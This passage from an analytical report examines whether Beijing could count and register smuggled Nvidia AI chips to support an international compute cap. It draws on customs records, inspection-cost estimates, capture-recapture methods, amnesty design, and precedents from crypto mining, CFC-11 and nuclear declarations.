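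Importers in China have much less reason to lie. Chinese law doesn't prohibit the chips as such, and a company registered for value-added tax can usually deduct what it pays at the border from the tax it collects on sales. An honest declaration therefore costs the company little and gives it papers that corporate customers want. So a smuggler could sensibly declare the same server as a box of components in Kuala Lumpur and as a server in Shenzhen. The mismatch fits this behavior well but doesn't prove it.

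A Chinese import declaration contains much more than the published totals. The importer must give the product's name, specification, model, value and quantity, as well as the receiving company and destination district. Customs officers could search those entries for Nvidia's server models, which outsiders can't do. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used export records of individual shipments from outside China to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in all, to two Chinese companies.

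If smuggling explains the whole difference, Chinese customs has declarations for about 180,000 H100e. That would be 62 percent of Epoch's low estimate for the end of 2025 and 11 percent of its high one. The share would be higher if importers also declared chips that came through Hong Kong or elsewhere, as they may have. Any chips that crossed in false boxes or hidden in trucks would have left no usable declaration.

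### Approved plans in western China

Local governments sometimes know which chips a developer wants before any arrive. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 data centers that planned to use more than 115,000 H100s and H200s. The developers named the chips in their permit documents, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. One state-owned site in Yiwu county, Xinjiang, was to house about 70 percent of the capacity. Elsewhere, the energy company Nyocor planned to install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, starting with 2,000 chips.

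These were plans, and there was no direct evidence that the developers had obtained the chips. American officials told Bloomberg that they doubted any network could supply more than 100,000 of them to one country, and two senior Biden administration officials estimated that all of China had about 25,000. That estimate now looks far too low. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that by October 2026 US officials believed smugglers had brought in more than 115,000. The officials did not say that these chips had gone to Xinjiang or Qinghai.

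By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won contracts to supply AI computing, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Chinese government statements also described a finished data center in Xinjiang with 24,000 petaflops of capacity, which Tom's Hardware equates to about 12,000 H100s. If H100s supplied all of that capacity, they would make up roughly a tenth of the planned total, but Huawei's chips could provide the same capacity.

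In November 2025, Beijing reportedly ordered state-funded data centers not to use foreign chips, which may have changed the plans. If the order applied in Yiwu, the permit may still list tens of thousands of Nvidia chips while the building holds Ascend chips or none. An official who added up the approvals could therefore count chips that nobody bought.

Some plans mix several kinds of hardware. NDTV describes a tender for a site in Urumqi with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards and 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. An inspector who checked only whether the site had reached its planned 20,000 petaflops wouldn't learn whether the H200s had arrived.

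### Official surveys of computing capacity

Chinese ministries monitor computing capacity, but their published targets mostly concern the total amount. In October 2023, MIIT and five other agencies issued a plan that sets national goals in operations per second. The total attributed to the National Data Administration is in similar units. A site can report its share of such a total without saying who made its chips.

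A later MIIT plan, published in May 2025, may require more detail. It aims to connect public computing centers across the country by 2028 so that customers can find and use spare capacity, and it calls for standard identifiers for computing resources. Customers need to know which chips a cluster contains and how many are free, so a working network would probably record the type, quantity and location of the chips it offers. However, officials could attach an identifier to a whole cluster without recording serial numbers or how the chips reached China.

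The network would also miss chips that nobody offers for rent. ByteDance, for example, has no need to advertise a cluster it uses to train its own models. So even a detailed MIIT database of public centers could leave out many of the largest private sites.

National totals may be estimates rather than counts from a list of machines. CAICT's published studies estimate capacity largely from annual server shipments and average server performance, which requires no information from owners. Whether this method covers smuggled servers depends on whose shipment figures CAICT uses, since a manufacturer that thinks it sold a server to Malaysia won't report it as a sale to China.

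Foreign researchers have even less information. Another Federal Reserve (2026) page treats the figures for verified Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound, partly because the country's computing infrastructure is so opaque.

### What local files and private brokers leave out

Local officials and managers may send Beijing false reports even when their own records are accurate. A county that wants investment has a reason to report a large computing park before the servers arrive. After the order against foreign chips, the manager of a state-funded center had a reason to describe an Nvidia server as domestic. A national total built from such reports could both overstate capacity and understate the smuggled share, and these errors wouldn't cancel out.

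Officials would also have to recognize when different files describe the same server. The Shanghai rack might appear in an import declaration, a loan filing and a survey of the data center, under a different company's name each time. Serial numbers would resolve most of these cases, but procurement notices and capacity reports may not include them. Without them, officials adding up the files could count one rack three times and miss another.

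Private brokers, who handle most smuggled chips by Epoch AI's estimate, are a bigger gap in the records. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may have advertised the same servers, and some may have advertised servers they only hoped to find once a customer had paid.

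A broker who sells to a company normally has to issue a tax invoice, which the tax authorities hold electronically. The invoice may name the model, the quantity and both companies, so it could be an important record of gray-market sales. But a seller who wants to hide a deal can describe the goods vaguely or take payment without an invoice. Nobody outside the tax system knows how often accelerator sellers do this.

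### Which information is missing and which is only scattered

"Collected but not combined" best describes procurement notices and loan filings. Both are in official systems, and foreign researchers with less access than a Chinese ministry would have already found restricted chips listed in them. If Beijing has no list of these purchases, it is because nobody has compiled the records. But the notices cover very few chips, and it is unclear how many servers the loan filings cover.

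The same is mostly true of customs declarations. Officials have published totals by product code, but there is no public sign that anyone has sorted the declarations by Nvidia model. Customs never collected that information for servers that importers misdescribed or hid. The approvals in Xinjiang and Qinghai show what developers intended, but not what is in the buildings today. Unless inspectors went back to look, officials may never have collected that information either.

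The evidence that Beijing has combined information without admitting it is strongest for legal chips. The NDRC reportedly approves each H200 purchase, so it should know how many of those chips each company has received, yet the public has learned about the approvals mainly from unnamed sources. Officials may also have a partial list of smuggled chips, because to enforce the November 2025 order they had to find out which state-funded projects had installed foreign hardware. Such a survey would include smuggled H100s as well as legal H20s. No one has publicly reported that such a list exists, and it would leave out privately funded data centers.

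The available evidence suggests that Beijing holds enough records to identify many smuggled chips, perhaps including a large share of those that came through Malaysia, but nobody has shown that its files cover most smuggled chips. Malaysia is short of records too, despite American pressure to track the chips. The Rakyat Post reports that in late November 2026 the country's trade minister was still urging Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers. China has been under no such pressure, and a private company there that paid a Shenzhen dealer cash for B300s without an invoice may not appear in any official file.

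## Whether China could build a register of the chips quickly

Existing files would give Beijing a start on a register, but officials would still have to question owners and visit data centers. This would probably take a few months for large sites. Officials could need years to find small clusters whose owners don't want attention, and they might never find some of them. China has announced no plan for such a register, so the steps and timings below are a reconstruction, and numbers without a named source are assumptions.

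### From a legal order to a working list

Beijing would first have to make owners declare their chips. China's Statistics Law already requires companies to answer official surveys truthfully and bars officials from using answers that identify a company for anything other than statistics. That might be enough for a single count, but a lasting register would probably need a new regulation specifying which chips it covers, who must report them and the penalties. The State Council, China's cabinet, can issue one without a vote in the legislature.

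The rule would work better if both the chip's owner and the data center's operator had to report, because the operator can see servers that a company renting space may not report. Each report would give the chip's type, serial number, owner and location. A well-run data center could produce most of this within hours, because the standard management software for Nvidia's chips lists the model and serial number of every chip in a server.

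Officials would then compare the declarations with invoices, loan filings and other records. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried in The Straits Times, shows how much such records can reveal. Reporters went through hundreds of pages of filings at China's central bank, which described servers that companies had pledged as security for loans, and found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at three companies with ties to Alice Huang. The filings never named Nvidia, so a search for its name would have found nothing. They listed serial numbers for "AI high-performance servers" or "modules", which the reporters looked up on the websites of Supermicro and Gigabyte.

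Four hundred servers with eight chips each hold about 3,200 chips, or 0.7 percent of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate. But the reporters looked only at companies linked to one family, while Chinese officials could search every filing.

The manufacturers' records are less useful for finding a chip's current owner. Supermicro told the newspaper that it did not do business with the three companies. According to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang told senators that Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain and that he was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from media reports. Nvidia can often identify a chip's first buyer, but that doesn't help much after two or three resales. Beijing also could not ask for Nvidia's sales records without alerting Washington.

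Electricity and network records would show inspectors where else to look. China's state-owned grid companies know which customers draw heavy power around the clock, and its state-owned telecom companies know which buildings have unusually fast connections. Neither kind of record identifies chips, and refrigerated warehouses also draw power day and night, so inspectors would still have to visit.

During the visit, inspectors would put a numbered seal on each server and match it to the serial numbers they read from the chips. Printed labels are easy to change. American prosecutors allege that workers in one smuggling ring replaced Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Software should still recognize a relabeled chip, because a new sticker would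 not change the digital security certificate that Nvidia builds into each data center chip when it makes it, as described in CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026).

The register would then need constant updating. Owners would have to report each sale, and anyone who scrapped a chip would have to hand it over or prove it was destroyed. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and 15 percent changed hands, officials would have to process about 93,000 changes a year, or about 370 every working day. If owners failed to report one change in ten, about 28,000 entries would be wrong after three years, or 6 percent of the register.

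### What it would cost to count known machines

Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips, which would fill about 58,000 servers at eight chips each. If one inspector can check 20 servers a day, or one every 24 minutes, the count would take about 2,900 inspector-days. A team of 200 could finish in three weeks. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Epoch's range and for a much slower pace, which might apply if inspectors had to open each machine.

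| Smuggled chips by the end of 2025 | Eight-chip servers | Inspector-days at 20 servers a day | Inspector-days at 5 servers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211,000 | 26,000 | 1,300 | 5,300 |
| 466,000 | 58,000 | 2,900 | 11,700 |
| 1,086,000 | 136,000 | 6,800 | 27,200 |

Even in the worst case, 200 inspectors would need less than seven months. At an assumed $500 per inspector-day including travel, the median case would cost about $1.5 million, or half the price of one B300 server in Shenzhen.

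The calculation assumes that every machine is in a known place and that inspectors lose no time between sites. If a tenth of the servers were at small sites with two servers each, and each site took an inspector a full day, those visits would add 2,900 inspector-days. Inspectors would also have to check legal servers, because smuggled ones aren't marked. China's 1.5 million H20s would fill 187,500 servers and roughly quadruple the work. The calculation also leaves out any chips that arrived in 2026.

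Inspectors could save time by sampling. If a site declares 1,000 servers and 5 percent of the entries are false, inspectors who check 60 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. But they can't find servers that the owner left off the list by sampling only the declared ones.

Even with these corrections, counting known machines is not expensive for a government of China's size. The earlier example of Beijing's incentives used an invented figure of $2 billion for the extra cost of counting late, and inspectors' wages are far lower than that. A figure that large makes sense only if Beijing has to search for hidden chips for years, or if an incomplete count damages its relations with other governments. If neither is likely, the case for waiting is stronger than the example suggested.

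### Where undeclared chips might be

The difficulty of the search would depend mostly on the number of owners. The next table shows that number for three average holdings, chosen to span the range of reported gray-market orders. It uses a figure of 1.25 kilowatts per chip, from Tom's Hardware's estimate of the power that H200s would need in Hong Kong.

| Average chips per owner | Number of owners | Power each owner needs |
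|---|---|---|
| 24 | 19,400 | 30 kilowatts |
| 250 | 1,900 | 310 kilowatts |
| 2,000 | 230 | 2.5 megawatts |

A grid company would have little trouble finding 230 customers with a new load of 2.5 megawatts each. A 30-kilowatt load would be harder to spot, because a busy restaurant might use as much. The real market must contain owners of all sizes. Nobody has published the distribution, but the large owners probably hold most of the chips. If so, officials could find most of the computing power well before they found most of the owners.

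Some owners may also be companies not known for AI work. Epoch's cases include a $120 million order for about 2,400 chips by a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch still lists those chips as allegedly smuggled, so an inspection that checks installation may not detect smuggling.

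Chinese inspectors would have more power than Nvidia's. WKYU reports that, according to Huang's testimony, Megaspeed was unwilling to let Nvidia examine part of its hardware. Nvidia's main remedy was to stop selling to the company, whereas a Chinese official with a legal order could enter the data hall. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case show that owners may still try to deceive inspectors, which is a good reason to read the chips' certificates instead of counting servers.

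### Estimating the missing chips from two lists

Beijing could estimate how many chips it had missed by making a second list without using the first. Ecologists count fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For chips, the first list would be the owners' declarations and the second an audit of randomly chosen sites. The estimate is

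*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *N* is the total number of chips, *n*₁ is the number that owners declared, *n*₂ is the number that auditors found, and *m* is the number on both lists.

Suppose owners declare 300,000 chips, auditors find 100,000, and 60,000 chips are on both lists. Sixty percent of the audited chips had been declared, so the declarations presumably cover about 60 percent of all chips. Dividing 300,000 by 0.6 gives an estimated total of 500,000. The two lists together contain 340,000 different chips, so about 160,000 are on neither list.

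This works only if a chip's chance of appearing in the audit doesn't depend on whether its owner declared it. Owners who hide their chips break that assumption. If China also has 200,000 chips in unmarked workshops that their owners don't declare and auditors don't know about, the true total is 700,000. But none of the three inputs changes, so the formula still gives 500,000, which is an estimate of only the chips that the two methods can reach.

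Less extreme hiding has a similar effect. If a chip in a big, well-documented data center is more likely to appear on both lists than one in a back room, *m* is larger than it would be by chance and the estimate is too low. This is the most likely error, because an owner who avoids declaring chips usually has reason to avoid auditors too.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If auditors concentrate on places that declared nothing, fewer of the chips they find will be on the first list. If the overlap were 30,000 instead of 60,000, the estimate would double to a million. Altered serial numbers also reduce the overlap, because officials don't recognize chips that are already on the first list. If they missed a tenth of the matches in the original example, the estimate would rise to about 556,000.

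The formula can also look far more precise than it is, because the usual margin of error treats every chip as a separate draw. In this example, that margin is only about 2,300 chips either way. But owners declare or hide a whole hall of servers at once, so a few decisions by large companies could change the total by tens of thousands. Auditors would learn more from visiting many small sites than from counting every chip at a few big ones.

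A third list, such as one compiled from repair shops or loan filings, would help show whether the first two missed the same owners. It would still omit owners who stay off all three. For them, Beijing would have to rely on informants, or on an upper limit on the number of chips, drawn from customs records and foreign sales data.

### What disappears while Beijing waits

Smuggled chips are harder to trace once the broker that handled them has closed. Many smuggling schemes depend on companies that exist only to place an order. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that one group described the chips as generic computer parts and used straw purchasers, who claimed to be buying for customers in America or other permitted countries. Once such a company has dissolved, its invoices are hard to find, and its staff may be too.

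Resale makes the chips even harder to trace. If a tenth of the chips held by small owners changed hands without papers each year, officials would have lost track of more than a quarter of them after three years. A large cluster might also be split into dozens of small ones as its owner sells older hardware. Repairs create another problem. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, so owners rely on independent workshops, which can move working chips from one broken server to another. After a few such repairs, the server's serial number no longer shows which chips are inside, and an old sales record may lead to a machine with none of its original chips.

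Much of this lost evidence concerns where a chip came from. A compute cap would require knowing which chips exist now, so the loss matters less for the count than for a criminal case. But an import record with no matching declaration is one of the few signs that a chip is missing from the register, so without import records it is harder to check that the register is complete.

Large sites would be nearly as easy to find in 2029 as today. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs about 12.5 megawatts, and the grid connection, transformers and cooling equipment stay in place when the owner relabels the servers. Bank records also remain after shell companies close. American investigators found that Alan Hao Hsu and his company had received more than $50 million in transfers from China, and Chinese authorities can see the sending side of such payments.

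Employees will also remember the chips. Technicians who installed banned servers usually know what they were, and many people handle a large delivery. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. The bill still needed House approval after the Senate vote. Beijing could offer its own rewards and would have far better access to the people involved.

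### Amnesty and what owners fear

An amnesty that protected owners from punishment for how they obtained the chips they declare would encourage more of them to come forward, leaving officials fewer chips to search for. In recent years, Chinese customs has waived or reduced penalties for importers who reported certain violations themselves, but that policy does not cover deliberate smuggling.

Threats alone may not persuade owners to declare their chips. An owner with ten B300 servers, worth 220 million yuan at the latest street price, would have to pay 13 percent of that, or about 29 million yuan, in back taxes and related expenses if he declared them. If he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that inspectors will find the servers anyway, the penalty would have to exceed 286 million yuan, more than the servers are worth, to make declaring worthwhile. At a 50 percent chance, 57 million would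 be enough. Waiving the taxes could also persuade him to declare, without a larger fine or more inspectors.

Registration could also benefit owners, who could sell, insure or borrow against a server more easily if a register number served as proof of lawful ownership. Buyers might then start to refuse unregistered chips, which would put pressure on the brokers.

However, owners probably fear that Beijing will shut down their servers more than they fear back taxes. Officials have told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips and ordered state-funded data centers to remove foreign ones. The news site AsiaOne reports that Beijing has also kept about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. An owner could reasonably conclude that officials might want his servers switched off too. Forgiveness for past violations would do little for him unless he also got permission to keep using the servers.

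Beijing can't protect chip owners from US penalties. In November 2025, federal agents arrested Benlin Yuan, the head of the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company, whom prosecutors accuse of helping to get Nvidia chips past US export controls. He faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted. A company with staff, customers or bank accounts in the United States therefore has good reason to stay off a register, while a Chinese firm that does all its business at home has less to lose. The proposed US whistleblower rewards would add to the risk, because any clerk who handled a declaration could report it for money, at least where the United States had a realistic chance of collecting a fine.

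Officials could reduce this risk by keeping owners' names separate from the chips' serial numbers. Each agency would use the same secret key to turn serial numbers into codes, and a central office would match the codes without seeing who owned which chips. That would be enough for the two-list estimate. But inspectors would still need addresses to visit, so someone would have to keep a record linking codes to owners, and that record would be useful to American investigators.

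Some owners might declare more chips than they have. Suppose the government let each company buy new chips every year equal to 10 percent of its declared stock. A company with 1,000 chips could buy 100, but if it declared 1,500 it could buy 150. To reach the higher number, it could list broken chips or borrow servers for inspection day. Exaggerated declarations could also offset hidden chips, so that the national total looked right even though the list was badly wrong.

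In January 2026, while Chinese officials were still considering a quota for H200 purchases, they asked some companies to pause their orders, partly to keep them from stockpiling chips before the rules were settled, according to CNA's *China asks tech firms to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips*. Companies could also rush to declare chips before a quota is set.

Beijing could discourage companies from exaggerating their holdings by basing quotas on what they held at a date before the announcement. Companies would then have to prove when they got their chips, and for smuggled chips the proof may be an invoice from a broker that no longer exists. Beijing could instead promise that declarations would never affect quotas. Companies would then have no reason to exaggerate, but they would also have less reason to declare their chips.

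### Chips that report where they are

Location software could do part of the inspectors' work. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, runs on the customer's servers and collects information about the chips, including the delay in their connection to Nvidia's servers. Each chip signs the information with its built-in certificate so that Nvidia can tell it is genuine.

The delay roughly measures distance because signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a reply comes back to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away and can't be in China. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. Short distances are harder to measure this way because ordinary network traffic can easily hide small differences in delay. Shenzhen, for example, is about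 30 kilometers from central Hong Kong, which adds only 0.3 milliseconds to the round trip.

The software was optional when Nvidia first demonstrated it in 2025, and the company planned to start with its Blackwell chips because older ones have weaker security features, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The policy announced in late November 2026 makes it compulsory for some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes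 with new strict guidelines attached*.

Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that in early December leaders of both chambers agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the version that a House committee approved in March as light regulation that doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional press release, lists location verification among the act's requirements. Both could be right if the act requires some check on a chip's location but lets companies choose the method.

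These measures mostly concern future exports. The owner of a smuggled H100 in Chengdu has no reason to install Nvidia's software, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no data.

Beijing also has strong reasons to keep the software out of China. Its internet regulator had already questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in the H20. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, Fleet Intelligence contains no GPS device or remote switch, which should ease fears that Washington could turn the chips off. But it sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, and it is meant to support audits by the US Commerce Department. If Chinese data centers used it, Washington would have a better record of China's Nvidia chips than Beijing has.

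A Chinese agency could write its own software and have the chips report to a server in Beijing. It would still depend on Nvidia's certificates to establish each chip's identity, though Nvidia has no obvious reason to issue false ones. Huawei could build a similar feature into its accelerators. Such reporting would make it much easier to keep a register of large sites up to date, but owners would have to install the software first, so it wouldn't reveal chips they chose to hide.

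### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has already tried to shut down a large stock of privately owned computing equipment. Bitcoin miners use specialized machines to make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the network rewards correct guesses. China had more of this computing power than any other country until the government banned mining in mid-2021.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) tracked what happened next, using location data from mining pools, which combine the work of many miners. China's reported share of world mining fell to practically zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.29 percent in September. In January 2022 it was still 21.11 percent, second to the United States.

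The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month to explain the sudden return. They thought it more likely that many had kept working and used foreign proxy services, which disguise a computer's location, until they felt safe enough to switch to Chinese ones. If so, mining in China never fell to zero. Proxies could distort the later figures too, though the researchers believed the problem was moderate outside such shocks.

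The Cambridge figures imply that China had about 40 exahashes per second of mining capacity in January 2022 (one exahash is a billion billion guesses). At 100 trillion guesses per second each, a good rate for the time, that would take about 400,000 machines. If each machine used 3 kilowatts, together they would have drawn 1.2 gigawatts, about twice what Epoch's median number of smuggled chips would need. The miners hid much of this by using electricity from outside the public grid and spreading their machines over many small sites.

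Bitcoin miners were still operating in China years later. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026), which reports data from the research service Hashrate Index, puts China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining power at 12 percent. Because the world total has grown, that share comes to about 114 exahashes per second, nearly three times China's figure for January 2022. The two sources use different methods and newer machines are faster, so the number of machines may not have risen.

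Small clusters of AI chips resemble these mines. Both consist of expensive machines that fit in a truck, are easy to resell and earn money wherever power is cheap. A local official may want to keep that income and so prefer that inspectors stay away. The persistence of mining could therefore reflect unwillingness to stop it as much as inability, and the location data can't distinguish between the two.

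Large training clusters are harder to hide than mining machines. Mining machines work independently and need very little bandwidth, so a miner can put ten in a barn. Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange data constantly over fast links, so companies usually put them in one building or a few connected ones. A company could hide a few servers that answer customers' questions much more easily than a cluster that trains a frontier model.

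The miners also had a stronger reason to hide than owners of AI chips would, because coming forward would have cost a miner his business, while a chip owner who trusted an amnesty could keep his. If owners expected Beijing to remove their chips, they would probably behave much more like the miners, and outsiders would have trouble measuring the result because AI servers don't report to public pools.

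### The hidden production of CFC-11

Chinese enforcement was more successful against CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, had required countries to stop producing it by 2010, but global emissions began to rise after 2012. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and a year later traced much of it to eastern China by measuring air that had drifted to stations in South Korea and Japan. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says that new production was the likely cause and that Chinese authorities had recently found and closed some illegal plants, but not how many.

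Later measurements from the same stations showed that eastern China's emissions had fallen sharply, to about 5 gigagrams (5,000 metric tons) in 2019. That was roughly 10 gigagrams below the yearly average for 2014 to 2017, and no higher than before the illegal production began.

It is less clear how much of the fall came from the exposure. Emissions of two related chemicals dropped a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests production was already declining during 2017 and 2018. Some producers may have stopped before scientists had said anything in public. Government inspections probably contributed, but the air samples can't show how much.

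In this case, as with smuggled chips, private firms broke an international restriction for profit, and the central government acted visibly only after foreigners had noticed. Beijing's interests were different, however, because China had signed the Montreal Protocol and gained little from cheaper foam, while smuggled chips break only American rules and are valuable to Chinese developers.

Anyone with the right instruments could also measure the gas from another country, so Beijing could not hide a failure and could prove a success. Nvidia servers use electricity and give off heat, but so do all other computers, so no station in South Korea can pick them out in a Shanghai office block.

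Stopping production also did not remove the CFC-11 that factories had already made. Much of the illegal gas is still inside foam in buildings and appliances and will leak out slowly. Scientists estimated that by 2019 eastern China's store of it could be up to 112 gigagrams larger than before 2013, about 22 times the region's emissions that year. They inferred this from the air samples, without a list of the buildings. Similarly, if Beijing shut down the trade in smuggled chips now, it would still have several hundred thousand of them to find.

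## Whether uncounted chips would undermine a compute cap

Beijing could tolerate a register that missed some chips if it were only for its own planning, but under a compute cap another government would rely on the total. A limit on China's stock of chips needs a baseline declaration, and a government that hasn't counted its chips can declare the right number only by luck. A rival with its own estimates may then mistake an honest error for cheating.

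### A cap of 2 million H100e

Suppose that China had agreed to hold no more than 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and that its legal and domestic chips came to exactly 1.2 million, the figure that Epoch AI's estimates imply. Whether China kept the agreement would then depend on whether its smuggled chips exceeded 800,000 H100e.

| Smuggled chips, in H100e | China's total | Position under the cap |
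|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (Epoch's low estimate) | 1.49 million | Room for 510,000 more |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.86 million | Room for 140,000 more |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 2.8 million | 800,000 too many, or 40% above the cap |

China would be over the limit if it held more than 800,000 smuggled H100e. The chance of that is about 35 percent, assuming a lognormal distribution that roughly matches Epoch's median and range.

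An honest mistake could also lead to a real breach. Suppose the median estimate is right, but officials find only 290,000 of the smuggled H100e and declare a total of 1.49 million. They would believe that China could add another 510,000. If it did, it would have 2.37 million, 18 percent above the cap, though its records would show that it had complied.

Outside estimates alone could neither confirm nor refute any declaration between 1.49 and 2.8 million, and they could make a true declaration look false. Suppose Beijing counts carefully and reports 300,000 smuggled H100e. On the same curve, the chance that the real number lies between 250,000 and 350,000 is only about 7.5 percent. Suppose also that American officials had thought Beijing as likely to be honest as not, and had expected one cheating government in three to pick a number in that range. After the declaration, they should put the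 chance of honesty at about 18 percent. These inputs are invented, but in general an honest count looks less credible the further it falls below what outsiders expect.

Negotiators could set a looser cap to allow for the uncertainty. With a cap of 3 million H100e, China would comply even if Epoch's high estimate were right. But if the low estimate were right, China could double its computing power without breaking the agreement. Negotiators could instead define the cap as a percentage of the computing power each side declares, but then both governments would gain by overstating how much they have.

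### Admitting to the chips

Even with an accurate count, Beijing would have reason not to declare the smuggled chips. Declaring them would confirm smuggling that its foreign ministry has declined to acknowledge, and the US might punish the owners. But leaving them out would violate the agreement from the start.

If China reported only a national total, American analysts could still estimate how many of its chips were smuggled. Washington knows roughly how many chips American companies have sold to China legally, and it has estimates of Huawei's output. If Beijing declared 1.86 million H100e, analysts could subtract 1.2 million for legal and domestic chips, which would leave 660,000 smuggled. Beijing could still dispute that number, because outsiders disagree about how much to subtract. ChinaTalk's figure for legal and domestic chips is 1.36 million, which would leave only 500,000. A list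 by chip type would remove most of the doubt, since any B200s on it would have to be smuggled.

Leaving the chips out of a declaration would be risky because a few well-documented ones could expose the omission. The Blackwell rack that journalists traced to a Shanghai data center holds 72 chips, far too few to matter under a cap of 2 million. But if Beijing had declared that it had none, that rack would prove the declaration incomplete, and Washington would reasonably ask what else was missing.

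A confidential declaration would spare Beijing public embarrassment, but it wouldn't protect the chips' owners, because it would go to the government most likely to punish them.

### An immunity clause and its price

A promise of amnesty from Beijing can't bind American prosecutors, so the agreement itself would need an immunity clause. No government is known to have proposed one for smuggled chips. At a minimum, the US would have to promise not to put Chinese owners on its Entity List for holding chips that Beijing had declared, and not to use the declaration as evidence against them. Under the second promise, which lawyers call use immunity, prosecutors could still bring a case, but only with evidence they had found some other way.

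Washington would probably refuse to extend the clause to the people who ran the smuggling routes. An American server executive on trial for diverting chips has no obvious claim to protection under a treaty about China's computing power. But it would be hard to separate owners from smugglers if a Chinese owner had also arranged the purchase through a shell company abroad, because Beijing would want the clause to cover him and American prosecutors would see him as the smuggler.

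In return, the US would want a cut-off date, because otherwise smugglers could bring in more chips during the negotiations and have them forgiven. The date would have to come before the talks became public, and Beijing would have to show that the chips it declared had arrived by then. Washington would also want inspectors to visit the sites, Chinese customs to stop later shipments, and every forgiven chip to count toward the cap. It might also ask for the names of foreign middlemen, which would be a large concession because they may also supply goods that Beijing still wants.

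Beijing would doubt that the promise would last. A president can keep a company off the Entity List, but his successor can add it, and Congress can impose its own sanctions. A treaty would be harder to reverse, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. The Senate has passed a bill to reward informants who report chip smuggling, so many senators would probably object to forgiving the buyers.

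Washington's most useful offer might be to let Nvidia repair declared machines and supply spare parts, which would greatly benefit their owners. But this would also reward companies for buying from smugglers, while competitors that obeyed American rules had made do with slower chips. An American negotiator would have to decide whether a better baseline was worth that.

### Two nuclear declarations

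States have had to declare sensitive stocks before. In two well-known nuclear cases, one a failure and the other a success, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had to judge whether a first declaration was complete.

In May 1992, North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant and its waste. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so inspectors could use the ratio between the two to date the separation. The samples pointed to several campaigns between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium in the waste didn't match the plutonium North Korea had shown inspectors.

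The inspectors therefore knew the declaration was wrong but couldn't tell whether grams or kilograms were missing. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites that it suspected of holding waste. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

South Africa declared its nuclear material in October 1991, a few months after joining the same treaty. Its declaration was also hard to check, because the country had been enriching uranium outside full IAEA safeguards for years. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to work out how much enriched uranium it should have produced, and at first the result didn't match the declared amount. South African officials supplied more records and let inspectors into places the declaration didn't cover. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence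 that the inventory was incomplete.

Six months later President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The declared inventory already included the uranium from the bombs. South Africa had reported it truthfully without saying that it came from bombs, and the treaty didn't require it to say so. The IAEA then checked the dismantling too, and didn't conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

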